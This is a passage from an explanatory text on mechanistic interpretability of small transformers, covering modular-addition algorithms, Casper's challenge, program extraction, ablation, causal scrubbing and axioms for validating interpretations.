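Since a pizza model can have clock-like logits, a model described as a clock might be a pizza. To test this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped neurons by frequency and, for each pair $(a, b)$, treated the inputs to a group's neurons before ReLU as the coordinates of a point. In a clock, attention would already have added the angles, so the points would form a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point, whereas in a pizza they would fill a disc.

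The ordinary transformer from the original comparison, which was supposed to be a clock, gave a disc. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in its points, as they did for the constant-attention model. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of transformer had very similar distributions of neuron phases. The researchers proved that if each neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, and the two phases follow the same distribution, the points form either a disc or a torus, the surface of a ring. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The torus appeared in networks without attention that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of summed.

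Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to their neurons' activations after ReLU, but this need not contradict the point above, because ReLU itself creates products from a plain sum of waves. Their measurements of the attention heads are harder to reconcile with a pure pizza algorithm, since two heads seem to multiply at frequencies 35 and 52. At the other three frequencies, the feed-forward layer receives nearly a sum of waves, which is what the pizza algorithm starts from. The model modulo 113 may therefore use a mixture of algorithms, and plotting its neuron inputs one frequency at a time would show whether it does.

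*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) gives a broader description that covers clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a model that adds modulo 66, the wave of a neuron with frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron depends only on the remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, the wave almost repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron gives an approximate remainder, and several frequencies together identify the answer.

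Under this account, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks with embeddings fit that prediction well. If each frequency contributes a wave of height 1, the researchers' formula implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving every sum a margin above 0.4 for addition modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues' five models used between three and five frequencies. The account is more general than the clock or the pizza because it leaves out how the network combines the two inputs, so it can't replace working out the steps a particular model takes.

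Work from 2026 has concentrated on why training produces these patterns, using two-layer networks that are not transformers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled phases in a network that adds modulo 23. They describe the evenly spread phases as a majority vote in which the neurons' individual errors cancel. The cancellation isn't complete. If each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU, averaging over all phases leaves

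$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c))$$

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer, 1, gets the strongest support, but 6 and 3, which are twice 3 and twice 5 modulo 7, get half as much. He and colleagues also proved that the frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The winner tends to be the frequency that starts out largest and has its input and output phases best aligned.

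Their analysis assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from the training data. In modular addition, raising $a$ by one shifts every answer by one, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts. Early in training, each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others, while weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, eliminates the neurons that grow too slowly.

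The idea of adding angles extends to multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies it to a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime, where taking discrete logarithms turns products into sums. Its summary of earlier work still presents the clock and the pizza as two different algorithms, so the newer view isn't yet fully accepted.

The accounts agree that a typical network of this kind uses waves, that most neurons specialise in one frequency, and that the logits are largely sums of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The claim that attention does the essential multiplication now looks doubtful for one-layer models. In deeper transformers, McCracken and colleagues found neurons after the first layer that respond to waves in $a+b$ as well as to separate waves in $a$ and $b$, so the angles may already be partly added by then. They don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why one-layer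 networks learn every available frequency without a trained embedding but only a handful with one.

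## Writing the reading as a program and comparing it with the model

A reading in words often leaves some cases undecided. For example, "attend to the largest number and copy it" doesn't settle what a max-of-four model answers on 52, 51, 51, 51, where the 52 gets only about half the attention. A program has to return an answer for every input, so writing one forces the researcher to decide such cases. When every input can be tried, a computer can then compare the program with the model on all of them.

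It is best to finish the program before scoring it. On a finite domain, adding an exception for each mismatch will always produce a perfect match, but it turns the program into a copy of the input-output map. Mismatches can still lead to a better reading if they point to a general rule that the weights support.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

When a model is nearly always right, any program that solves the task will nearly always agree with it, whatever method the model uses. For example, a program that always returns the largest of four numbers agrees with the average max-of-four model on 99.92% of inputs, but predicts none of the model's errors. Reproducing those errors is a stronger test, because a program is unlikely to do so unless it has something in common with the model's method.

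The constructed model with nine possible inputs, which gets (1, 0) and (2, 1) wrong because of its direct path, shows how the measures can differ. Here are the scores of three programs that might describe it:

| Program | Correct answers | Matches with the model | Model's errors reproduced | Average margin error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and copying only | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 0 of 2 | 0.70 |
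| The same, with six times the attention on the last token | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 2 | 0.44 |
| Attention, copying and the direct path | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 2 | 0 |

The margin error compares the gap between the model's two highest logits on each input with the gap between the program's logits for the same two tokens. The program with the most correct answers describes the model worst. The other two programs match all nine answers, and only the margins show that one of them places the fault in the wrong part of the model. Another common measure of logit error is the average squared difference between the two sets of logits, after subtracting each input's average logit.

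The match rate also needs a baseline, because a program that always gives the more common answer will match a yes-or-no model at least half the time. It also helps to plot the mismatches on the same grid as the model's outputs. Mismatches where the model's margin is tiny may come from small approximations, but a block of them at large margins suggests the program lacks a rule.

### Casper's challenge

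In 2023, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper set a challenge to test these methods on a task its solvers had not chosen. He invented a rule that labels every pair of numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1, and trained a one-layer transformer on half the pairs. The model reads the two numbers and a fixed third token, and gives its answer at that third token. It has eight attention heads, 1,024 neurons and no layer normalisation.

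The 12,769 answers fit in a 113-by-113 image, with black for 0 and white for 1. Casper published this image next to an image of the correct labels but kept the rule secret. Contestants had to find the rule and explain how the network works. The model is correct on 98.6% of pairs and wrong on about 180. Casper pointed out that the errors lie near the curved edges in the image.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn saw no clear pattern in the model's QK tables, so they froze the attention by replacing each head's weights with their average over all inputs. The frozen model was correct on 92.7% of pairs and agreed with the full model on 92.9%. With only two possible answers, these figures also reveal how many errors the two versions share. If $s$ is the fraction of inputs that both get wrong, then

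$$0.929 = 1 - 0.014 - 0.073 + 2s$$

so $s$ is about 0.008, or roughly 100 inputs. The frozen model therefore repeats more than half of the full model's errors. If its errors fell at random, it would repeat only about 13. However, it also makes about 830 errors that the full model doesn't.

Freezing the attention makes the next step simple. Just before the feed-forward layer, the residual vector at the third token is now a constant plus one vector for the first number and another for the second. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that two directions in this space contain nearly everything that matters for the answer. For numbers $a$ and $b$, their reading amounts to this program:

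$$\text{answer 1 if } f_1(a) + g_1(b) > t_1 \ \text{ and } \ f_2(a) + g_2(b) > t_2, \quad \text{otherwise 0}$$

Each of the two conditions filters the image, and the feed-forward layer combines them with AND. The functions $f_1$, $g_1$, $f_2$ and $g_2$ are lists of 113 numbers that come from the weights. The program matches the frozen model on 97.9% of inputs. It matches the full model on only 91.5%, with about 1,085 mismatches.

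Most of these mismatches come from freezing the attention. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied only the thresholds and the AND to the full model's residual vectors, they matched 97.4% of its answers. They thought of the changing attention as noise that slightly shifts each filter's total. The frozen model's errors would then occur where a total is close to its threshold, and a plot of the errors largely fit this prediction. They also swapped activations between inputs that are equivalent under the reading, which left most answers unchanged.

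Casper's secret rule would agree with the full model on 98.6% of inputs, compared with 91.5% for the two-filter program. But the rule would reproduce none of the model's errors, and it describes the task without explaining the mechanism. Counting how many of the model's 180 errors each program reproduces would be a more useful comparison.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the model had largely memorised the shapes in the image in a compressed form and filled in the unseen points from their neighbours, so they thought nobody could recover the rule from the weights. How much the model compresses the image depends on how many bits each number needs. At 32 bits per number, the four lists take up 14,464 bits, more than the 12,769 bits of the image itself. At eight bits, they would take up 3,616.

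Casper declared the challenge solved, with the qualification that the rule behind the model's data was still missing. He agreed that the result was not a general defeat for mechanistic interpretability, since the researchers had explained most of what the model does. But he saw it as a counterexample to the hope that networks learn neat underlying programs, which he blamed on researchers choosing convenient problems. He also thought it weakened the case for studying networks to learn about the world, because even a very good account of a model's mechanism may not reveal the rule behind its data.

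Casper's main criticism was that the solution didn't explain why the errors cluster at curved edges when the model had learned the image's irregularly spaced horizontal bars very well. A later analysis by another researcher suggests a partial answer. A horizontal bar depends only on the first number, while a curved edge depends on both. After attention, a linear readout of the residual vector recovers the first number every time but the second only 78% of the time, so the model may be placing edges without exact information about the position in the row.

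The same researcher found that attention does more than add noise. Unfreezing one of the eight heads raised agreement with the full model from 92.9% to 97.1%, and unfreezing a second raised it to 98.9%. But imprecise knowledge of the second number should also blur straight diagonal edges, so it doesn't explain what is special about curves.

### Building a model from the reading

The later researcher also tested a reading by setting the weights of a new transformer by hand to follow it. In this reading, each row of the image has one of six colour patterns, such as all black or black then white, and the model learns where the colour changes. The new transformer gave the correct label for every pair.

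The hand-built model proves that a transformer can run such an algorithm, but not that the trained one does. It is right on the 180 pairs that the trained model gets wrong, and it uses a slightly different set of components. The researcher acknowledged that a plausible algorithm could work perfectly and still be the wrong account of the trained model. A more demanding test would be to put a hand-built part into the trained model and check whether the outputs stay the same.

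A program may match all of a model's answers but work differently, even when we know exactly how the model works. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes a model that continues the sequence "aabaab…" and gives a program of eight machine instructions for the same task. The program checks the last token, then the one before it if necessary, and returns b only if it finds no b. Working through the transformer's weights shows that the program and the transformer agree on all 62 possible inputs. The transformer passes all 27 cases in the published test, but these cover only six different inputs because the text repeats and the model sees only the last five tokens.

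The transformer uses a different method from the program. It counts each a as 1 and each b as −1, and averages the last two values. The average is 1 after "aa", 0 after "ab" or "ba", and −1 after "bb". The answer is a after "ab", "ba" and "bb", but the margin is 3,071 after "bb" and only about 1,024 after "ab" or "ba". We could not predict this difference from the program's eight instructions.

Hand-building takes time, so in 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. It works with RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, use this example, which reverses a sequence:

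```
opp = length - indices - 1
flip = select(indices, opp, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "cat", the positions are 0, 1 and 2, so `opp` is 2, 1 and 0. `select` works like attention and matches each position with the one `opp` gives. `aggregate` then copies the tokens from the matched positions, which produces "tac".

Researchers can test an interpretation method on a compiled model, whose program they already know, by checking whether the method recovers that program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes collections of 121 and 86 RASP programs for such tests. Success on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones, because a compiled model has only the components its program needs. The same paper describes a way to translate compiled models into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained models,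 which makes the test more realistic.

### Training models that convert to code

Friedman and colleagues instead trained transformers that a computer can convert directly into Python. Each component reads a fixed set of earlier variables and writes a new one to its own place in the residual stream, so the layers' contributions don't mix as they ordinarily do. Each attention head must attend to exactly one position, following a rule it learns in training. Because such rules have no gradient, the researchers trained a smooth version of the model and then rounded it to a discrete one.

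The Python program matches the discrete model by construction, so scoring it against the model would add nothing. But the program may still be hard to understand. The best one for reversing a sequence was 1,893 lines long, or 713 after automatic pruning, while the RASP version takes three lines. Friedman and colleagues found that training had trouble discovering the general solution. With a vocabulary and maximum length of 16, models that started from random weights got about 24% of tokens right. When they set all the attention rules and the choice of variables by hand, two of three training runs reached 99.9%. Leaving just the second head's attention rule to training reduced accuracy to between 18.5% and 40.3%.

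*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to ordinary numbers. In its "Discrete Transformer", every variable is a single number, attention only moves numbers between positions, and small feed-forward networks do the arithmetic, usually on two numbers at a time. After training, the method tests whether each head follows a known pattern, such as always looking back a fixed distance or finding the largest recent number. It then searches for a short formula that reproduces each small network's outputs. Unlike a direct conversion, this can introduce errors, so the program needs to be compared with the model. *Weights to Code* treats heads that fit no known pattern as noise or duplicates, which is reasonable only if removing them leaves the model's answers unchanged.

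### Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for ordinary transformers. The method first rewrites the whole model as a program. Each route through the attention heads becomes a separate variable, indexed by tokens or positions where possible, much like the tables for one- and two-layer models. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear step can replace each layer normalisation. The method then removes every part whose removal hardly changes the outputs, and replaces the remaining matrices with simple rules such as "the key equals the query" where it can.

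The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. On the task of finding the most common character in a string, the full program had 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model, and both shrank to three lines. The three-line program averages the tokens to get each character's share of the string, then uses those shares to set the logits.

The program for sorting closely resembles the reading that Qi and Zhong reached by hand, in which attention picks out the next larger number. In the program, the feed-forward layer then turns the mixture of attended numbers into a clear choice. When no larger number remains, attention spreads out, which leads the feed-forward layer to choose the end marker.

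Huang and colleagues accepted a program if, on at least 90% of randomly chosen inputs, its top prediction matched the model's at every position that counted in training. They trained the models on sequences shorter than 50 tokens and tested the programs on lengths up to 150. The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which models could handle the longer sequences, and for 9 of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. It failed for all the models that couldn't handle the longer sequences.

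A program could miss a rare but important case entirely and still pass the 90% bar. The successful models are also nearly always right, so any correct program for the task would match them well. Better evidence that a program reflects the model's computation is that the method builds it from the model's own weights by removing parts. When every input can be tried, a researcher could go further and list every mismatch, starting with the inputs the model gets wrong.

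### Language models reading weights

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra a network that plays the video game Breakout. The network isn't a transformer, and Astra had written its weights directly, without training. Both models could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network. Each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

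The same two readers also wrote programs for three weaker networks, including one that scored only 1 point at Breakout, compared with over 500 for the best network. These programs matched their networks in every state tested, including the mistakes, so the readers can't have written them simply from knowing how to play Breakout well.

However, these networks were unusually easy to read. Only 815 of the first network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, whereas nearly all the weights in a trained network are. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) likewise found that 99% of the parameters in 21 transformers with written weights are exactly zero, and most of the others are small whole numbers or powers of two. When Goworek and colleagues gave Astra some networks that had been trained on new games, it usually identified where things were on the board but missed much of how the games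 worked. In one game, the player hits moles by choosing the action that normally does nothing, but Astra described stepping on a mole as enough to hit it.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to predict the outputs of one-layer transformers from their weights. At first, the model had to simulate the whole feed-forward layer in one step, and its accuracy stalled at 45%. A classifier given only the vector entering the layer, without the layer's weights, reached 45.1%, and the language model had learned the same shortcut. When it instead did one matrix multiplication at a time, while ordinary code handled the other operations and their order, it reached 99% accuracy on transformers it had not seen in training. But the researchers supplied the sequence of steps. This result therefore shows that the language model can do the arithmetic but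 doesn't provide a shorter account of any transformer's algorithm.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could read a network's weights without tools or special training. The model received all the weights of image-recognition networks, which are not transformers, as plain text and had to work out what images each network had learned to classify. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a famous set of photographs of animals and vehicles, it named the dataset with at least 90% confidence. It also noticed that the output weights divide the ten classes into two groups, which are the vehicles and the animals.

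A control experiment showed that Claude took the class names from CIFAR-10's usual order. The researcher reordered the outputs, which didn't affect the network's accuracy. Claude found the two groups in their new places but still named the classes in the usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. It also decided that a network trained on satellite images to 99.57% accuracy recognised animals, and it took the output for trees to mean "frog".

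Most of these tests were single runs, and following about 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader. Claude's calculations about individual layers were mostly accurate, but it reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle ones. The paper proposes testing more directly, by giving the language model a specific input and asking for the network's exact logits. For a transformer whose every input can be tried, a researcher could instead ask for a program and run it on all the inputs.

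## Testing the mechanism by changing activations

A program that matches a model on every input may still reach its answers in a different way, as the comparing and counting networks did. A researcher who has tried every input can still test for this by changing an activation inside the model, using the reading to predict the new answer, and running the rest of the model to check. Interventions can create combinations of activations that no input produces, so they test predictions that the complete input-output map doesn't cover.

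### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Zero ablation sets the output of part of the model to zero, which shows what the model would do without that part. Mean ablation replaces the part's output with its average over all inputs. This keeps the part's usual contribution but removes everything that varies with the input. Resampling ablation replaces the output with the part's output on a different input, called the donor, to test whether the model needs the part's information about the current input.

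The constructed model that picks the larger of two tokens is small enough that we can try zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling on it. Its direct path makes it get two of its nine inputs wrong. Suppose an interpretation leaves out the direct path, and we want to know whether that matters. On average, the path adds the same amount to all three logits, so mean ablation gives the same answers as zero ablation. For resampling, we can run each of the nine inputs with the direct path's output from any of the nine, which makes 81 runs.

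| Direct path | Correct answers | Same answers as the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 77.8% | 100% |
| Set to zero | 100% | 77.8% |
| Set to its average | 100% | 77.8% |
| Swapped, average of all 81 runs | 85.2% | 77.8% |

Every intervention improves accuracy, so a researcher who checked only that accuracy didn't fall would wrongly conclude that the interpretation could ignore the direct path. The last column shows that the path affects the answers. The average for the swaps also hides that accuracy rises from 0 to two-thirds on (1, 0) but falls from 1 to two-thirds on (0, 1). It is therefore safer to compare the answers after an intervention with the model's original answers, one input at a time.

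The swap percentages are exact because the 81 runs include every possible donor. In a large domain, researchers have to draw donors at random and estimate the average. For a model that takes pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, testing every swap of one part takes $12{,}769^2$, or about 163 million, runs, and each run only has to recompute the stages after the swap. A max-of-four model has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ pairs of input and donor. But its direct path depends only on the last token, so 64 donors per input cover every case for that path, and about 1.07 billion runs are enough. The same runs would also reveal the most damaging swap.

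In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argued for resampling over the other two methods. When researchers claim that an activation doesn't matter, they usually mean that it contains no information relevant to the task. Replacing the activation with one from a random donor removes that information while keeping the activation's usual range of values. Researchers rarely mean the stronger claim that the model never uses the activation at all, because the right test of that claim would be to replace the activation with an enormous number, which would wreck almost any real model.

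Zero and mean ablation can instead produce values that the ablated part never has. In modular addition, for example, the embedding places numbers around circles. The average of the points on a circle is its centre, where there are no numbers. The later layers never received such a value in training, so their response to it may be arbitrary. If that response raises the model's estimates, ablation will look harmful on inputs where the estimate was already too high and helpful where it was too low.

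Resampling has a milder version of this problem. The swapped value does occur on some input, but it may never occur together with the other values. In the counting network, the second neuron is 1 only when the first is 2. Taking the second neuron's value from "b b" while running "a a" gives the pair 0 and 1, which no input produces.

A backup part can completely hide the effect of ablating the main part. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model trained with dropout, a method that switches off random parts during training. The main part normally helps to produce the answer, and a backup replaces it only when it is switched off. In a simplified version, suppose the main part outputs +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the two answers are equally common. Its average output is zero, so both zero and mean ablation activate the backup, accuracy stays at 100%, and the main part looks useless.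 If the output comes from a random donor instead, it is still +1 or −1, so the backup stays off and accuracy falls to 50%.

Resampling can miss a backup part that is always active. If two parts both write the answer, one three times as strongly as the other, then swapping the weaker part never changes the result. The researcher has to swap both to see that the answer depends on them. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects such problems to the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation, which underlies these tests. It argues that interpretability researchers often assume the theory's benefits and ignore its pitfalls.

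### Causal scrubbing

Resampling one part tests one claim, while a reading usually makes several claims about how parts fit together. Causal scrubbing tests them all at once. Any reading implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a neuron only registers whether a number is greater than 3, for instance, its activation for 5 should work just as well when the number is 8. The method makes as many of these swaps as the reading permits:

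1. Write the reading as a series of steps, and match each step to a part of the model.
2. Choose a reference input, whose answer the model should still give after the swaps.
3. Start at the output and work backwards. For each matched part, choose a random donor for which the reading's step has the same value as for the reference input.
4. If something feeds into that part but the reading treats it as unimportant, take its activation from any input at all.
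5. Repeat this for the earlier parts, with new donors, until reaching the tokens.
6. Run the model with these activations, record its performance, and average over many reference inputs and donors.

If the reading is right, performance should stay about the same.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used this method to test their reading of the transformer from Casper's challenge, in which the answer is 1 only if two filters both exceed their thresholds. They began with the residual vector just after attention, which has 128 numbers, and changed its coordinates so that the first two directions corresponded to the two filters. The reading then permits these swaps:

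- The other 126 directions don't matter, so their values can come from any input.
- Only the side of the threshold matters in the first two directions, so each value can come from any input on the same side.
- If the second filter is below its threshold, the answer is 0 regardless of the first, so the first direction can come from any input.
- If the first filter is below its threshold, the second direction can likewise come from any input.

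If both filters are below their thresholds, making the last two swaps at once could put both filters above them. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore made the first of these two swaps, recalculated the filters, and then made the second.

| Swaps made in the full model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 98.6% |
| Other 126 directions | 97.1% |
| Other 125 directions, leaving a third one alone | 99.3% |
| Other 126, and the first two within the same side | 94.1% |
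| Other 126, and the first where the second filter fails | 96.6% |
| Other 126, and the second where the first filter fails | 96.2% |
| All permitted swaps | 94.1% |

The score falls from 98.6% to 94.1% after all the swaps. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn attribute one or two points of the drop to ignoring the third direction, and another two or three to treating each filter as either on or off.

However, their write-up describes the score in two ways. The text next to the results describes it as the share of correct labels, with a maximum of 98.6%. The summary describes it as the share of answers that match the unchanged model's, which would make the starting point 100%. The summary's description is probably right, because the score of 99.3% is above the stated maximum.

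If so, 94.1% is close to the best score we could expect from this interpretation. The thresholds and the AND match the full model on 97.4% of inputs. After a swap, an exception in either the reference input or the donor can cause a mismatch. If exceptions are equally common for both answers, the expected score is about $0.974^2 + 0.026^2$, or 94.9%. The swaps therefore revealed little error beyond the known mismatches. They also tested only the second half of the interpretation, because they began after attention had combined the two numbers.

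The score could be computed exactly. If one donor supplies all 126 unimportant directions, each swapped vector combines values from at most three donors, so there are about 2.1 trillion combinations. Each neuron's input is a sum of three pieces that can be calculated in advance, so a graphics processor could probably run every combination within a day.

### Readings that are too coarse

A wrong reading can get a perfect score if it isn't detailed enough. One wrong reading of the comparing network is that it counts the b's and answers 1 if there is exactly one. Suppose we match this count to both neurons together. The only different inputs with the same count are "a b" and "b a", and exchanging their neuron values leaves the output at 1, so the reading passes.

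A more specific version of the reading matches the count to the first neuron and "are there two b's?" to the second. This permits more swaps, because the answer to the second question is no for "a a", "a b" and "b a", so the second neuron's value can come from any of these three inputs. Averaged over every permitted swap, accuracy falls to two-thirds on the comparing network but stays at 100% on the counting network, which this version describes correctly.

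At the other extreme, the reading "the network outputs 1 if the tokens differ" describes the whole network as one step. This reading will pass the test on any network with the right outputs, so passing is no evidence about what happens inside. A pass supports a reading only at the level of detail the researcher gave.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that are the same on every input tested. Testing every possible input removes coincidental matches that a small sample might contain, but it doesn't help when two different calculations give the same result on every input.

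The original test of causal scrubbing shows how hard it can be to make a reading both detailed and accurate. Redwood Research used it on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. According to the reading, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind. Another head checks that, counting from the right, there are never more opening brackets than closing ones. The researchers then specified in more detail where these heads got their information.

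They scored each version of the reading on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is its loss with the labels shuffled. The basic reading scored 93%. Adding detail about the first two heads lowered the score to 88%, adding detail about only the third lowered it to 84%, and adding both lowered it to 72%. An earlier version that left out the check on the first bracket scored 88%, so a reading can miss a real step and still score fairly well.

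The scale also makes poor results look better than they are. Shuffling the labels gives a loss of 4.30, because the loss is large when a confident model is wrong. A score of 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, more than twice the 0.57 that a model would get by ignoring the brackets and always giving a 26% chance of balance, the true proportion in the data.

In a later comment on the post, co-author Buck Shlegeris said its core contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon such work within months. Shlegeris suggested that few others had adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad, "because they actually are unimpressive". Another commenter replied that researchers had used it on many very small models with decent success.

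### Comparing every step

Causal scrubbing measures how swaps affect the final output, but it never directly compares the values in an interpretation with those in the model. Suppose part of a model stores $1/x$ for a positive number $x$, but we interpret it as storing $x$. Two inputs have the same $x$ exactly when they have the same $1/x$, so both descriptions allow the same swaps and get the same score.

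*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024; final version at ICML 2025) proposes conditions, called axioms, that require each step of a reading to match the model. The researcher divides the model into $n$ parts and the reading into $n$ steps. Each step also needs a translation $\alpha_i$ from the model's activations after part $i$ into the reading's terms, and a translation $\gamma_i$ from the reading's values back into activations.

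Let $m_{1..i}(x)$ be the model's activations after its first $i$ parts on input $x$, and $r_{1..i}(x)$ the reading's value after its first $i$ steps. The function $m_{i+1..n}$ runs the rest of the model, and $m(x)$ is the model's final answer. The four main axioms are:

| Axiom | What has to be equal |
|---|---|
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(m_{1..i}(x))$ and $r_i(\alpha_{i-1}(m_{1..i-1}(x)))$ |
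| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(m_{1..i}(x))$ and $r_{1..i}(x)$ |
| Component replaceability | $m(x)$ and $m_{i+1..n}(\gamma_i(r_i(\alpha_{i-1}(m_{1..i-1}(x)))))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $m(x)$ and $m_{i+1..n}(\gamma_i(r_{1..i}(x)))$ |

The equivalence axioms compare intermediate values, while the replaceability axioms put the reading's value into the model and compare the final answers. In the component versions, each step starts from the model's own activations, so errors from earlier steps don't carry over. The prefix versions run the reading from the beginning, so errors can build up. Each equality has to hold on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues estimate $\epsilon$ from a sample and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, but when every input can be tried, one could count the failures instead.

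These axioms can separate $x$ from $1/x$ if the translations must be linear. The points $(x, 1/x)$ lie on a curve, and no straight line passes through more than two of them, so no linear translation works for three or more values. If any translation is allowed, $\alpha_i$ can calculate $1/x$ itself, and the wrong reading passes the test. Readers of such a test therefore need to check how much of the computation happens in the translations.

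### A transformer that checks logical clauses

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a transformer trained to solve 2-SAT, a logic problem. The input is a list of clauses, each containing two conditions, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Their formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables, so each formula has at most 32 choices to check. But each of the 20 conditions can be any of the five variables or its negation, which gives $10^{20}$ possible formulas, far too many to run.

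The model has two layers, with one attention head in the first and four in the second. Its accuracy on new formulas was 99.76%. In the first layer, the second condition of each clause attends mainly to itself and to the first condition. In the second layer, the final token, where the model gives its answer, attends mainly to these second conditions. The researchers concluded that the first layer combines each pair of conditions into a representation of the clause. They also calculated from the weights that, in every possible formula, a second condition gives more than half of its attention to its own clause, except in the first clause, where any remaining attention goes to an opening bracket that contains no information.

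Attention patterns didn't explain the second layer, so the researchers examined its feed-forward neurons. Only 34 of the 512 have a meaningful effect on the answer, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". Their activity depends on which of the 32 possible assignments of true and false satisfy the formula. This suggested that the model tries all 32, with different neurons responding to different assignments.

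A decision tree describes each neuron. The tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, trained to predict whether the neuron's activation would exceed 0.5. Each question is whether the formula is true under a particular assignment of true or false to the variables. One neuron responds when the formula is true with only $x_0$ true. Another responds when the formula is true with only $x_1$ and $x_2$ true, unless it is also true with only $x_4$ true or with all five variables true. The last step of the interpretation is an OR, which counts the formula as satisfiable if any of the 34 neurons is active.

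The researchers also tried a simpler description, in which each neuron has a list of choices and is active if the formula is true under any of them. The table gives upper estimates of the error for both descriptions.

| Step of the reading | Intermediate values differ | Final answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the clauses | under 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Predict the neurons with decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
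| Predict the neurons with simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simple lists predict the model's answers better than the decision trees do, but they are much worse at predicting its neurons. A researcher who compared only outputs would therefore choose the less accurate account of the mechanism. Even the decision trees get at least one of the 34 neurons wrong on nearly a fifth of formulas, so they describe this layer only approximately.

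The first row depends on ignoring the order of the two conditions in a clause. If order counts, the mismatch rises to 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable because "$x_0$ or $x_1$" means the same as "$x_1$ or $x_0$" and the second layer treats them almost identically.

The value given to active neurons in the second step is harder to justify. The researchers count a neuron as active above 0.5, but they set active neurons to 2 when they put the reading's prediction back into the model. When they used 0.5 instead, 24.9% of the answers changed with the decision trees and 13.5% with the lists. Each neuron's activation raises the "satisfiable" logit by at least 2.9 times its value, while the output from attention can lower it by nearly 6. One neuron at 2 is roughly enough to decide the answer, but one neuron at 0.5 may not be. In some cases the trained model probably adds up several moderately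 active neurons, so the reading's OR is a simplification.

To show why the prefix axioms matter, the researchers damaged the reading by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses, this affects about 10% of formulas. The component errors for the later steps didn't change, because those steps still started from the model's own activations. The prefix error rose from 18.2% to 21.2% for the neurons and from 1.3% to 3.2% for the final answer.

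### The verdict on modular addition

Palumbo and colleagues also tested Nanda and colleagues' interpretation of the transformer that adds modulo 113. They note that the original evidence resembles the two component axioms but doesn't test how errors build up from one step to the next. They divided the interpretation into three steps: the waves for $a$ and $b$, the waves for $a+b$, and the choice of answer. They concluded that the interpretation satisfies all four axioms, with an error of at most 0.0335%.

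That figure is the confidence limit for no failures in about 8,940 trials, the number of pairs held out from training. Running the other 3,830 or so pairs would give an exact count instead of a limit.

The test result depends heavily on what counts as a match. The first two steps produce continuous values, which almost never agree exactly. For the first step, the researchers rounded values to three decimal places. For the second, they treated values as equal if swapping them did not change the later results of either the model or the interpretation. The second step matched on every input by this standard, but on none when they rounded its values to one decimal place.

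Such a complete failure is likely even though the model follows the formula fairly closely. In the original analysis, the cosines and sines of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the model's corresponding values. That implies typical errors of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on waves that run from −1 to 1. With errors that large, all ten values would almost never round to the same decimals. The size of the errors would be more informative than a count of exact matches.

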